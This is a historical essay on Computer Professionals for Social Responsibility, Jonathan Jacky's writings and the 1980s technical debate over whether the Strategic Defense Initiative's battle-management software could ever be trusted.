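# Jonathan Jacky and the computer professionals' campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative

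## What was CPSR, and which military programmes did it oppose?

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American organisation of computer scientists, programmers and engineers that campaigned in the 1980s against handing military decisions to computers. It became best known for opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely called "Star Wars", which President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983 to research a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles. CPSR also opposed Strategic Computing, a separate Pentagon programme to build artificial intelligence and apply it to weapons. Many groups at the time attacked the ethics of the arms race, and Finn and DuPont (2020) argue in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* that CPSR stood out because its members asked whether the computers would work. Jonathan Jacky of the University of Washington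 wrote for the campaign in The Atlantic, in CPSR's newsletter and in its book Computers in Battle.

### A failed chip and a mailing list

The founders feared that a nuclear war might start by accident, and they had a recent example. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the command post of the Strategic Air Command near Omaha, Nebraska, showed two missiles heading for the United States from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The staff telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, and NORAD had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles, and a display in the Pentagon began to show submarine launches too. The duty controller sent the B-52 bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. In Hawaii, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The officers doubted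 the alert for several reasons and cancelled it after three minutes and twelve seconds.

NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would come back. It came back on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. Investigators eventually traced the fault to a single chip in a communications computer. To show that the line was working, the computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random numbers went into that field.

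The account comes from *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* by Alan Borning, a computer scientist at Jacky's university who studied accidental war for CPSR. He called it a grave oversight that such important data was sent without the standard techniques for catching errors. Borning acknowledged that better engineering would have fixed that fault, and he thought an isolated computer error was unlikely to start a war, at least compared with the other dangers. He worried more about a fault or human mistake during an international crisis, when both sides' forces would be on alert and reacting to each other. He also thought increasingly accurate missiles were pushing governments towards "launch on warning", a policy of firing before the enemy's warheads land. Such a policy would leave officers very little time to recognise a false alarm, as those at Omaha had done.

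Reagan's election in 1980 made all this feel more immediate to Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), then one of the leading computer laboratories. In October 1981, alarmed by the public statements of Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, he sent an email around the laboratory describing his fears and announcing a discussion group. Ornstein (2002) tells the story in his memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages*, and again in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015). He said that sending the message took some courage because his colleagues never talked politics at work. Replies came almost at once, and not everyone agreed with him. Some people thought he shouldn't raise such things in the office, and others answered that the country had to be strong.

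Those who shared his worry began to meet, and researchers and graduate students from Stanford joined them. PARC suited the group because a job at Xerox was one known way to do research without applying for money from the Pentagon, which funded much of American computer science. Early members told Finn and DuPont that PARC's managers did not support the activism but did not threaten anyone over it.

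The group settled on its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. It also warned the public, in an advertisement for the San Jose Mercury News, that computer failure, human error or both could start a nuclear war. CPSR incorporated in March 1983, according to the archival note in SNAC's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, and its first annual report named as its main concern "the increasing role that computers play in the arms race". Reagan gave his Star Wars speech on 23 March 1983. CPSR was therefore slightly older than the programme it became known for opposing, and its members had already spent over a year thinking about the consequences of errors in warning computers.

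### The two programmes

In his speech, Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He then ordered a study of the technology, which a team of more than fifty scientists and engineers carried out under James Fletcher. The Department of Defense published an unclassified summary of this work, the Fletcher report, in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). The team proposed years of research, after which the government could decide whether to go on to engineering. It thought the technical challenges "great but not insurmountable".

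The defence would try to destroy missiles or warheads in all four phases of a missile's flight. In the boost phase, the rocket engines burn and sensors can see them easily. In the post-boost phase, a small vehicle called the "bus" releases the warheads one after another, along with decoys. In midcourse, everything coasts above the atmosphere. In the terminal phase, the warheads fall through the air towards their targets. The team expected that one future booster could release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying it before it released them would leave the later layers of the defence with at least a hundred fewer objects to handle.

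Using several layers also made the defence look more effective on paper. If each of three layers lets through 10 per cent of the warheads that reach it, one in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The largest attack the Fletcher team considered had more than 30,000 warheads, launched all at once. About thirty of those would get through, which would still be devastating but far less so than 30,000. This calculation holds only if a failure in one layer does not make failure in the next more likely. The team was fairly comfortable with that assumption because it believed any one Soviet countermeasure would affect only one phase.

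In each phase the defence would have to perform roughly the same tasks, all of which required computers. It would first have to detect the launch. Satellites would watch the world's launch areas around the clock, and computers would have to recognise an attack in the sensor data, estimate its size and likely targets, and start the engagement. The defence would then have to track every object that might be a warhead. Each object needed its own record from release to destruction, which the team called "birth-to-death" tracking, and one sensor would pass the record to another as the object flew on. Most of these objects would be decoys or debris, so programs would have to sort them by comparing readings from different kinds of sensor, and keep the records of any they could not safely dismiss.

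The computers also had to use that file to assign weapons. They had to project the whole battle forward, match weapons to targets so as to destroy as many as possible, and repeat the calculation after every significant change. Then the system had to fire. The weapons the team considered included lasers, particle beams and projectiles that destroy a target by hitting it, all of which needed precise, current data on the target's position. Finally, the system had to check whether each target had been destroyed. A mistake could waste a second shot on a wreck or leave a live warhead for the next layer of defence.

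The Pentagon called the computing that would coordinate all this "battle management". The Fletcher team thought the software would be harder to develop than the hardware, and estimated that it would take about 10 million lines of code. The main technical dispute over SDI became whether anyone could trust such a program.

There was too little time to leave the decisions to officers, even with computers to advise them. As Goodwin (1987) explained in *SDI*, an article in the magazine Physics Today, the system would have seconds, or at most minutes, for choices that in a conventional war occupy reconnaissance experts, field commanders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President for days or weeks. One SDI official said that there might be "no time to wake the President". The remark alarmed people who remembered June 1980, when the officers at Omaha had used their three minutes to question what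 their screens showed. A defence designed to hit rockets while their engines still burned would need those minutes for shooting.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme, had a great deal of money, though much less than it wanted. Goodwin compared its first budgets with what the Pentagon had planned to request for missile defence before Reagan's speech. The figures below are in billions of dollars and include the Department of Energy's share.

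| Fiscal year | Plan before the speech | SDI request | SDI appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 |
| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 |

Over the three years Congress granted about $8.3 billion of the $11.4 billion requested. In 1985 it gave SDI slightly less than the Pentagon had already planned to request for missile defence. By 1987, however, the appropriation was almost 40 per cent above the old plan, so SDI was more than a new name for existing plans. Finn and DuPont put its total cost at $22 billion over eight years.

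All of that paid for research. A working system would have cost far more, and nobody knew how much. Goodwin reported 1986 estimates by the defence analysts Barry Blechman and Victor Utgoff. They put the cheapest version, with only ground-based interceptors, at $150 billion plus $9 billion a year to run. They put the most elaborate at $630 billion to $770 billion, including ten years of operation, even on optimistic assumptions about the technology.

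Strategic Computing was a much smaller programme than SDI, with a different sponsor and aim. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, began it in 1983 to advance computing itself, from circuits to artificial intelligence, and it cost about $1 billion over ten years. Its first three applications were a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle group. None was a shield against nuclear missiles. The public confused the two programmes, understandably, because both started in 1983, belonged to the Pentagon, had "Strategic" in their names and depended on computers doing things in battle that people had done before. Finn and DuPont, drawing on an earlier history by Reiss, argue that the government used confusion over names and objectives to promote SDI. It may have done so, but the names and dates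 alone would have confused most people. Eventually, even CPSR's own side made a mistake. The notice of its dissolution, the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, states that the group started in 1981 to question Strategic Computing, which did not yet exist.

### An organisation on the doctors' model

CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group from the 1960s that opposed nuclear war. The doctors had shown how people could take a moral position as professionals, drawing on what their work had taught them, and CPSR's members wanted to do the same with computers. They also copied the doctors' system of local chapters. The first chapter, in Palo Alto, set the national agenda in the early years, while the others chose their own projects. This freedom made it harder to keep a common focus. As early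 as 1983, a member in San Jose complained that the organisation was drifting away from the nuclear issue and asked the newsletter's editors to say what its focus was.

As a non-profit body, CPSR had to keep its work mainly educational, and its guidelines barred it from introducing bills or lobbying for them. Members could explain to any audience why they distrusted the software for a missile defence, but CPSR could not campaign for a bill to cut the programme's funds. Members wrote for the press and scholarly journals, published a quarterly newsletter, arranged public debates and toured the country with a slide show on the risks of computers in war. The rule probably did them little harm at this stage, since their authority came from their knowledge of computers, not of legislation.

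The work carried some professional risk. One major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities because the military funded so much of the field. Members were still far safer than workers in Silicon Valley's chip factories, where firms dismissed people for organising unions.

Ornstein came to think that the doctors' structure of local chapters had been a mistake for CPSR. He told the Computer History Museum that doctors live everywhere, whereas computer researchers clustered around Palo Alto, Boston and a few other places, and he wondered who in Montana would form a chapter. CPSR nevertheless grew quickly through the 1980s and peaked in 1988–89 with 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members. By 1991 membership had fallen to 2,100. Ornstein attributed the decline mainly to the fall of the Berlin Wall, which removed the sense of immediate danger.

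In 1990, with its money running out, CPSR accepted $275,000 from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned for freedom on computer networks, to work on civil liberties online. Much of its agenda shifted to privacy and free speech, although Ornstein and other early members doubted that computer scientists had any special expertise in those areas. CPSR continued with a shrinking membership until it dissolved in May 2013, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019).

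## What part did Jacky play beside CPSR's better-known figures?

Jacky was a writer for the campaign rather than one of its leaders. He explained SDI's software problem in a national magazine to readers who knew nothing about software. He did so before David Parnas, the software's most famous critic, went public. Historians have paid more attention to the campaign's leaders. Finn and DuPont worked through CPSR's archives and interviewed seven of its central members, but they never mention Jacky in the text of their history.

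### The leaders and an outside ally

Severo Ornstein, who co-founded CPSR, had worked early in his career on SAGE, the Air Force's computer network for defending the United States against bombers. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, was a founding member and was CPSR's president by 1989. He had earlier belonged to Computer People for Peace, a group active around 1970, and in 1984 he wrote about the choices facing researchers in a field funded largely by the Pentagon. Borning was CPSR's specialist on accidental nuclear war.

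Gary Chapman was executive director for six years. He and Ornstein looked for articles for the newsletter, and he edited *Computers in Battle* with David Bellin. Two of Jacky's three main texts therefore appeared in publications that Chapman helped produce.

Parnas, of the University of Victoria in Canada, was an outside ally. Programmers knew him for "information hiding", the principle that each part of a program should hide its inner workings from the others, so that someone can change one part without breaking the rest. He did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing. As Wordyard (2007) pointed out, he did not oppose SDI on moral or political grounds, and he accepted a seat on SDIO's advisory panel on computing for battle management. He resigned in 1985, telling SDIO that it could not reach its stated goals.

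Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter, explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software. American Scientist magazine published them in full, and Communications of the ACM, the journal of the main American computing society, reprinted them with a preface about the resignation. CPSR sold copies through its newsletter. The essays also reached the White House. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985), a folder from the files of Reagan's adviser Jack Matlock, lists the letter and essays.

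### Jacky's writings

The Atlantic published Jacky's "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" in June 1985. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, his online list of these writings, Jacky says the article reported on SDI and also explained artificial intelligence and software reliability to non-specialists. His next piece, for readers already interested in the campaign, was a report in the fall 1985 CPSR Newsletter on a debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists. The New York Times and other papers had covered the debate, but Jacky included more of what the speakers said and described how the audience responded. In 1987 he contributed a 38-page chapter on Strategic Computing to *Computers in Battle*, a book from a commercial publisher.

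Jacky believes that his Atlantic article was the first in a popular publication to explain that computing would be a serious problem for SDI. The claim is plausible if "popular" excludes magazines for scientists, because Science ran a full-page news story on the problem on 19 April 1985, some weeks before his article appeared. Ralston (1988) quotes the story in *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists. The reporter wrote that SDI might need as many as 100 million lines of error-free code. Edward Wegman of the Office of Naval Research, one of the programme's reviewers, told the reporter, only partly in jest, that nobody wanted "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon by mistake. An earlier explanation in a newspaper, or in a newsmagazine such as Time, would disprove Jacky's claim.

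Jacky was not far ahead of the others. Herbert Lin, another critic of the software, published an article in *Technology Review* in July, and *Science* reported Parnas's resignation on July 26. Still, Jacky had made his case in print before Parnas's essays were available to support it. In late July, John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence, was drafting an answer to the critics. His notes in *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy 1985) list Parnas, Lin and "Atlantic", which is probably Jacky's article.

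Jacky also wrote for electronic mailing lists, mainly RISKS, which Peter Neumann had started in August 1985 as a forum on the dangers of computers. RISKS Digest's *Summary of RISKS Volume 1, Collected in RISKS-1.46* (1986) lists two contributions from Jacky that January. One was about the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose book *Weapons and Hope* another member had just urged everyone to read. Chapman wrote on the same subject in the same issue. Jacky's other contribution, titled "Man in the loop and magnetic bottles", came during an argument over whether a human could stay in control of SDI. In March 1987 he posted about "smart" weapons.

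By 1989 Jacky was often passing on other people's evidence. He added very little comment to two June postings that appeared in a single issue of RISKS Digest (1989). In the first, he quoted parts of a trade-press report on a $507 million upgrade to the computers in missile launch centres. Two-man crews had been checking their launch orders by hand against code books, and the Air Force now planned to have a machine process the messages. He included the Air Force's assurance that a man would remain "in the loop".

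The second posting came from the newsletter of CPSR's Seattle chapter. Stan Shebs, a programmer, described joining Boeing in 1981 to help finish the software that planned routes for nuclear cruise missiles. He found some 40,000 lines of Fortran, written in a hurry by people who had since left. The missile had to correct its course by recognising stretches of ground on stored maps. Shebs reckoned that if it had a 98 per cent chance of finding each stretch and needed to find 10 to 20, as many as 40 per cent of missiles might miss at least one. (Multiplying his figures gives between 18 and 33 per cent.) Jacky also kept Shebs's more reassuring remarks that the team had tested the software exhaustively and that the precautions against an accidental explosion seemed pretty good.

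Jacky's own manner as an explainer is easiest to see in *Re* (Jacky, 1989), an October 1989 reply to a stranger on a military discussion group who had asked why SDI concentrated on beam weapons. Jacky told him that it didn't. He recalled reading that beams had received only about 20 per cent of the money even in their heyday, and he said that SDIO's plan for a first deployment relied entirely on interceptors that smash into their targets. He dismissed that plan with "In other words, forget it", citing cost estimates of around $100 billion from SDIO and $200 billion from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

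Jacky thought a newer scheme, "Brilliant Pebbles", was more politically plausible. It would put about 100,000 small satellites into orbit, each with its own computer to detect enemy missiles and steer into them, with little or no direction from the ground. The head of SDIO had claimed it would cost about $25 billion, which Jacky thought Congress might conceivably pay. He also corrected the questioner's belief that SDI's scientific critics had ignored interceptors, and told him which newspapers covered the subject best.

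Jacky signed these messages "University of Washington", and one of his addresses was in its computer science department in Seattle, though he gave no job title. His connection with the CPSR members around Borning is harder to document. He worked at the same university, and he read the Seattle newsletter and quoted it at length a year later. Seattle was an active centre for CPSR, which sponsored a symposium there in July 1987. *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing* (Schuler, 1987) was the call for papers. There is little evidence that Jacky gave public talks. His own list includes none, and he attended the MIT debate to report on it.

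### Why they spoke as professionals

Voters and members of Congress could not judge whether ten million lines of code would work. CPSR's members thought that they themselves could, and that this gave them a duty to tell the public what computers could not do. This duty was awkward because SDI and Strategic Computing promised their field a great deal of money. Finn and DuPont argue that this made the group more credible, because people had reason to believe experts who criticised projects from which they might have profited.

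Parnas described the opposite temptation in his letter of resignation. At the panel's first meetings, he wrote, "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone". He added that several of the early speakers could not hide their delight at the endless technical challenges. A goal that nobody can reach is attractive to researchers because the research never has to end. Parnas had sat with the people he described, which gives the charge some weight, but he was inferring their motives from their manner.

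CPSR's members disagreed about how far to rely on technical arguments. In 1982 several of them were already debating whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox PARC and co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, often led these discussions. The question was whether the group should say that military computing was wrong, or only that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing.

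The group settled on letting members discuss the morality of weapons at chapter meetings, while in public they were to comment specifically on what computers did in nuclear systems. This separation was never very strict. The general statement that Smith circulated said that members "deplore" the use of their skills for weapons that added more to the common danger than to security. In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman combined moral and technical arguments in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that artificial intelligence, like any computer system, may behave wrongly in situations that nobody anticipated, and concluded that nobody should use it for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. That conclusion also depends on a judgement about which risks are acceptable, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

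The technical approach let CPSR work with people like Parnas, who did not share its wider politics, but it gave members no argument against SDI if the software turned out to work. Some critics had objections that would still apply in that case and that required no knowledge of programming. In September 1985 Jeffrey Mogul posted a message to RISKS titled "Why I'm against even a reliable SDI". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that SDI offered a technological solution to a problem that people should solve morally.

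Winograd later applied the professional standard to CPSR's own work on civil liberties, which by 1991 came mostly from lawyers. He suggested splitting CPSR into one organisation for civil liberties and another for a "left-wing computer-professional community". The phrase shows that at least one leader saw the membership as political, whatever the group argued in public.

### The pledge to refuse SDI money

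Other scientists opposed SDI by refusing to work on it. In late 1985 an assistant professor of computer science at Berkeley circulated a petition, the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. Eight people signed it, including the leading theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum. They called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise", arguing that no defence could reliably protect the American population from a Soviet first strike in the foreseeable future, and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race and make negotiations harder. They promised not to seek or accept money from SDIO, and hoped to persuade Congress not to support the programme.

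The pledge's signers thus went well beyond computing, into the feasibility of the whole defence and its effect on Soviet policy, while CPSR kept to public education on a narrower subject. CPSR's approach required computer scientists to explain what was wrong with the software, whereas signing the pledge meant giving up a source of income. The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985) quoted organisers at one university who expected the refusal to hurt some researchers because other funds were getting scarce.

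Thousands signed anyway. Campus petitions merged into a single national pledge, and by October 1986 its organisers had told the Christian Science Monitor that nearly 7,000 faculty members and graduate students had joined, including nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 top physics departments. Those numbers showed how unpopular SDI was among academic scientists, but they were much weaker evidence about its software, on which most physicists had no special knowledge. Parnas had fewer people beside him but was a better witness on the software, because he had joined SDIO's panel before deciding that the job was impossible.

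### "Speaking beyond their competence"

McCarthy thought that the critics were passing off politics as science. In a letter of 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that they were "speaking beyond their competence" in order to help the campaign against SDI. He argued that no principle of computer science limits the size of program that people can make reliable, so the claim that the software was impossible was only an opinion. In his drafts he complained that people had confused the project's scientific merit with its political desirability. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto had a similar suspicion about criticism of large systems in general. He wrote that a demand to test the worst case is "often a disguised call for a system's cancellation", because such tests are seldom feasible.

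McCarthy had a point. CPSR's founders had organised against the nuclear arms race before SDI existed, so they were unlikely to study the programme and approve of it. In *Speaking as scientists* (2003), Rebecca Slayton, a historian of the missile-defence debates, compares the computer professionals with the physicists. The physicists could treat SDI's weapons as fairly simple systems governed by known physical laws, and they reached some agreement. Computer professionals had no such laws to cite and had to argue from the complexity of large systems and the way people produce them. They remained divided between theory and practice and never agreed to the same degree.

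Yet the charge of political motive does not fit Parnas, who had agreed to help SDIO and had no general objection to defence work. McCarthy was not neutral himself. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (McCarthy, 1985), he argued that if a missile defence "can be done, it should", because the balance of terror is bad and even partial protection is good. He had sent his opinion of the software to three influential Congressmen at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, one of SDI's main scientific defenders.

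McCarthy's evidence was not especially firm either. In his letter, he cited a telephone-switching program of 50 million lines as proof that larger systems than SDI's already worked. In a draft from a few days earlier, he had said the same program was about the length expected for SDI, 10 million instructions. He conceded to the readers of RISKS that the SDI programs would be "quite difficult" to write and verify, and would need dedicated people. He and Parnas disagreed about whether such people could succeed, a question both men were well qualified to address.

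## Could SDI's software be trusted? The critics' case and the defenders' answers

The Atlantic article explained software reliability and also reported what Jacky calls the "wide-eyed claims and predictions" that people were making for artificial intelligence. The subjects were connected because some officials expected artificial intelligence to write the missile defence's software. Herbert Lin quoted one of them, Major Simon Worden of the SDI office, in *Technology Review* that July, and Neumann (1985) repeated the quotation in *RISKS-1.2*. "A human programmer can't do this", Worden said. New artificial intelligence systems would write the program, and since every program needs debugging, artificial intelligence would have to debug it too.

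The detailed case against the software came mainly from Parnas. McCarthy thought Parnas was saying that nobody could write such a program. Parnas replied that he was making the "much weaker and safer" claim that nobody could know with confidence that the program did what its specification required, or that the specification was right. He wanted the sort of confidence a driver has that the car will start when he turns the key.

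In the 1985 MIT debate that Jacky reported for the newsletter, CPSR's Boston chapter asked four computer scientists whether SDI's software could be trusted. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum spoke against the software. Charles Seitz of Caltech and Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, who chaired SDIO's computing panel, defended it. Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist who later taught a course from the video, writes in *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) that the audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, said that planners imagined a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Computers spread across many satellites cannot all hold identical, up-to-date records of a battle, especially under attack.

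### How long would the program be?

Estimates of the software's length varied by a factor of more than ten. The Fletcher report gave 6 to 10 million instructions. A 1986 discussion in Partisan Review put it at ten to thirty million lines, and an Air Force research centre in Rome, New York, estimated 24.61 million. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a defence of SDI published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, acknowledged estimates as high as 100 million.

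Nobody had designed the system, so these estimates were all guesses, including the Air Force's, despite its two decimal places. McCarthy wrote in a draft that ten million was as good or bad a number as any other. Parnas told the MIT audience that his argument did not depend on size. Jim Horning, a software researcher who spent a day with SDIO's panel in August 1985, thought size did matter. He told the panel that every tenfold increase in a program's length brings a new set of problems, so experiments with million-line prototypes could not guarantee success with ten million lines.

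### The enemy's part in the specification

Before programmers can write a program, someone has to specify what it must do in each situation it will face. Soviet planners would choose many of the situations SDI would face. According to Bowyer's summary in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum argued at MIT that it is impossible to write software for a system whose specifications nobody can know in advance.

Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who advised the Pentagon, gave an example at a second debate, at Stanford on 19 December 1985. Dave Caulkins of CPSR described the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) and warned that his account might be biased. Planners expected the Soviet Union to build decoys that looked like real missiles and warheads. Garwin suggested that it could also make the real ones look like decoys. It could fire its many old boosters as decoys, program its real missiles to stagger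 in flight as the old ones did, and put real warheads on a few of the decoys. The defence could not then ignore any of them, even if it could tell the decoys from the real missiles.

The defenders replied that the critics were condemning a system that did not yet exist. Richard Lipton of Princeton, a member of SDIO's panel, asked how anyone could call the panel's proposal impossible when the panel did not know what it would propose. McCarthy still held this view in his notes for an *sdi debate* (1987), where he wrote that "The proposals have been refuted before being made." In 1985 he had also pointed out that the Soviet countermeasures would need their own computer programs, which would be hard to debug.

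That is a fair answer to anyone who said no possible design could work. But once SDIO settled on a design, Soviet planners could study it and change their tactics, so the uncertainty that worried Weizenbaum would remain.

### Testing without a war

According to a Boston Globe story, a realistic test of SDI "would require a practice nuclear war", and perfecting the system would take a string of them. Martin Moore, a software analyst at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, objected that engineers already relied on systems they could not fully test. He had written most of the central software for one such system, which destroys errant missiles launched from Cape Canaveral. If it failed to act, thousands of people could die, and if it acted by mistake, it could blow up a space shuttle. Moore thought the risk of failure acceptably low.

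McCarthy proposed that SDI's programmers simulate battles more stressful than any real attack and use program verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The Heritage Foundation later argued that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one, so exhaustive simulation would show commanders how the software would behave in war.

Simulation would certainly have found many errors but, as Bowyer explains in his analysis of Parnas's argument, a realistic test needs realistic sensor data from an attack whose form nobody knows. If the simulator's programmers make the same wrong guess about Soviet tactics as the defence's programmers, the test will not reveal the error. Verification has a similar gap, because a program can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is wrong. McCarthy claimed only that proofs would help with parts of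 the program. By 1987 he thought SDI needed neither artificial intelligence nor automatic verification, a view very different from Worden's plan.

At MIT, Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked. Parnas answered that NASA can delay a launch at the last second, whereas the President cannot telephone the Soviet Union and ask it to delay a nuclear war. NASA had delayed a launch in August, when a backup computer on the shuttle Discovery failed 25 minutes before scheduled liftoff.

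### The telephone network

Parnas said at Stanford that people cannot get software right before testing it. SDIO's panel, the Eastport Study Group, largely agreed. It wrote in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that "all systems of useful complexity contain software errors", and advised SDIO to minimise the errors and then design a system that could tolerate the rest.

The telephone network was the defenders' favourite example of such a system. McCarthy, who had given a figure of 50 million lines for AT&T's switching program, also cited 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He said the program had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it "in battle". Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, told a Senate subcommittee on 3 December that the network as a whole was more reliable than its parts. Parnas, who appeared at the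 same hearing, replied that AT&T's customers had used the network extensively and that no enemy was trying to make it fail (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

Barry Shein of Boston University doubted that the telephone network was as reliable as it seemed. A friend of his who had developed software at Bell in the 1970s had many stories of its failures. Shein wrote that someone whose call dropped at a Manhattan pay phone had no way of knowing that 25,000 other calls had dropped too. The caller redialled, and by then a backup system was usually running. A missile defence could tolerate very few such interruptions, since the boost phase lasts only a few minutes.

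McCarthy made a better argument in a 1987 letter. If programmers tested the system well, he wrote, the remaining bugs were unlikely to appear in a single attack. This relies on a real difference between SDI and the telephone network, which must run for decades and so will eventually encounter almost every rare combination of events. But the argument is less reassuring because an attack would not be a random sample of possible attacks. The Soviet Union would be looking for the unusual conditions that the testers had missed.

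### A defence in independent pieces

SDIO's own panel had lost confidence in the Fletcher design by August 1985. Horning found that its members accepted Parnas's judgement that existing techniques could not produce the software for it, and that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem. They wanted to know whether the software for a different kind of defence would be easier to produce.

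In December the panel, which called itself the Eastport Study Group, concluded that the necessary hardware and software could be ready within several years, provided that SDIO chose an architecture to suit the software. The architecture was the way the system divided its work among sensors, weapons and computers. Several contractors had instead designed their systems around the sensors and weapons, and treated battle management as something to add afterwards for less than 5 per cent of the total cost.

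The group thought that most of the proposed architectures, including the Fletcher report's model, were not feasible because they required overly sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. This was a remarkable conclusion for the Pentagon's advisers to reach five months after Parnas had left them. The criticism was a little harsh on the Fletcher team, which had presented its model as an ideal and itself warned against adding the software last.

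In the Fletcher model, every sensor and weapon had all the information that might be relevant to its job. The Eastport group preferred a hierarchy, like a military chain of command. Satellites would form local battle groups, which would track targets and fire largely on their own. They would send summaries up to the command authority and receive general orders from it. The group argued that a missile defence did not need a perfect central record of events, unlike a bank, whose records can become invalid if it loses even the smallest transaction.

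Looser coordination would waste some shots, because two satellites might fire at the same missile. The group found that tight coordination in such cases improved performance by only about 20 per cent. Giving up that improvement for software that people could write and test seems worthwhile.

The looser design would also help with testing. The group pointed out that nobody had ever tested the whole American nuclear force at once, but that if a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about four-fifths of such missiles to do so in a war. This estimate works because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If SDI consisted of similarly independent parts, tests of a few would show how the whole would perform. Bowyer thinks that Seitz, who presented the hierarchical design at MIT, never really answered Parnas on testing. The written report did answer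 him, but its answer depended on the parts being independent.

At Stanford, Lipton took the idea furthest by proposing no central battle management. Each platform in orbit would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat messages from other platforms only as advice. Different companies could write the software for different platforms, and he joked that the KGB could write some of it. Engineers could test each platform separately and add new ones at any time.

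Parnas, who had once taught Lipton, said that a collection of platforms is still a system, even if nobody calls it one. He argued that the platforms would have to interact because the defence would need all the information it could get. To show how clever people defeat systems, he described a fraud in which a $38,000 cheque carried one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The cheque went back and forth between the two banks until the money was long gone. Lipton replied that the whole banking system had not collapsed.

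The two men agreed about more than this exchange suggests. Lipton said the Fletcher report's battle management could not work and that he accepted many of Parnas's criticisms of it. Worden, who was also on the panel, said SDIO now believed battle management was possible if the elements were independent. Parnas thought there was probably enough time for a human to make the overall decision to fire. The remaining dispute was over whether the pieces of a missile defence could fail independently.

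### What a shared fault would do

A simple calculation shows why independence mattered so much. Marvin Goldberger, the moderator at Stanford, attributed 9,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union. In an illustrative case, all of them come at once against three layers that each stop 90 per cent. If the layers fail independently, one warhead in a thousand gets through, or 9 in all.

If there is also a 1-in-20 chance that one shared fault disables all three layers, the average number of warheads that get through becomes 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 9,000, or about 459. That is 51 times as many, even though each layer works as well as before in 19 cases out of 20. The average doesn't describe any one war, in which either about nine warheads or all 9,000 would arrive.

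After Lin objected that Moore's earlier figures assumed independent failures, Moore did a similar calculation for platforms. He imagined that a fault had already disabled one of 100 platforms. In the table that Neumann (1985) published in *RISKS-1.10*, if such a fault has a 70 per cent chance of disabling each of the others, there is about an even chance that at least 30 platforms respond correctly, and at 90 per cent, about an even chance that at least ten do.

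Moore admitted that he had no idea how likely such shared failures were. His example was a new Soviet method of hiding missiles from the sensors, which might fool every platform if it fooled one. Lipton's plan to use different programmers would give some protection against a shared coding mistake, but much less against a trick that none of the programmers had thought of.

### What is an uncertain defence worth?

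Parnas ended his Stanford talk by arguing that if Americans could not trust the software, they would act as if the defence were not there and keep their nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union would have to assume that the defence might work, and would respond in a way that was bad for the United States. The programme would therefore fail to make nuclear weapons obsolete even if the software was perfectly good without anyone knowing it.

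McCarthy thought this demanded too much. "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect", he wrote in his July 1985 notes. The Eastport group likewise expected early versions of the defence to make a Soviet attack less certain of success, and did not expect them to be nearly perfect. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, was still making this argument in 2001. Bowyer quotes him as saying even a missile defence that did not work properly would make an adversary "think twice".

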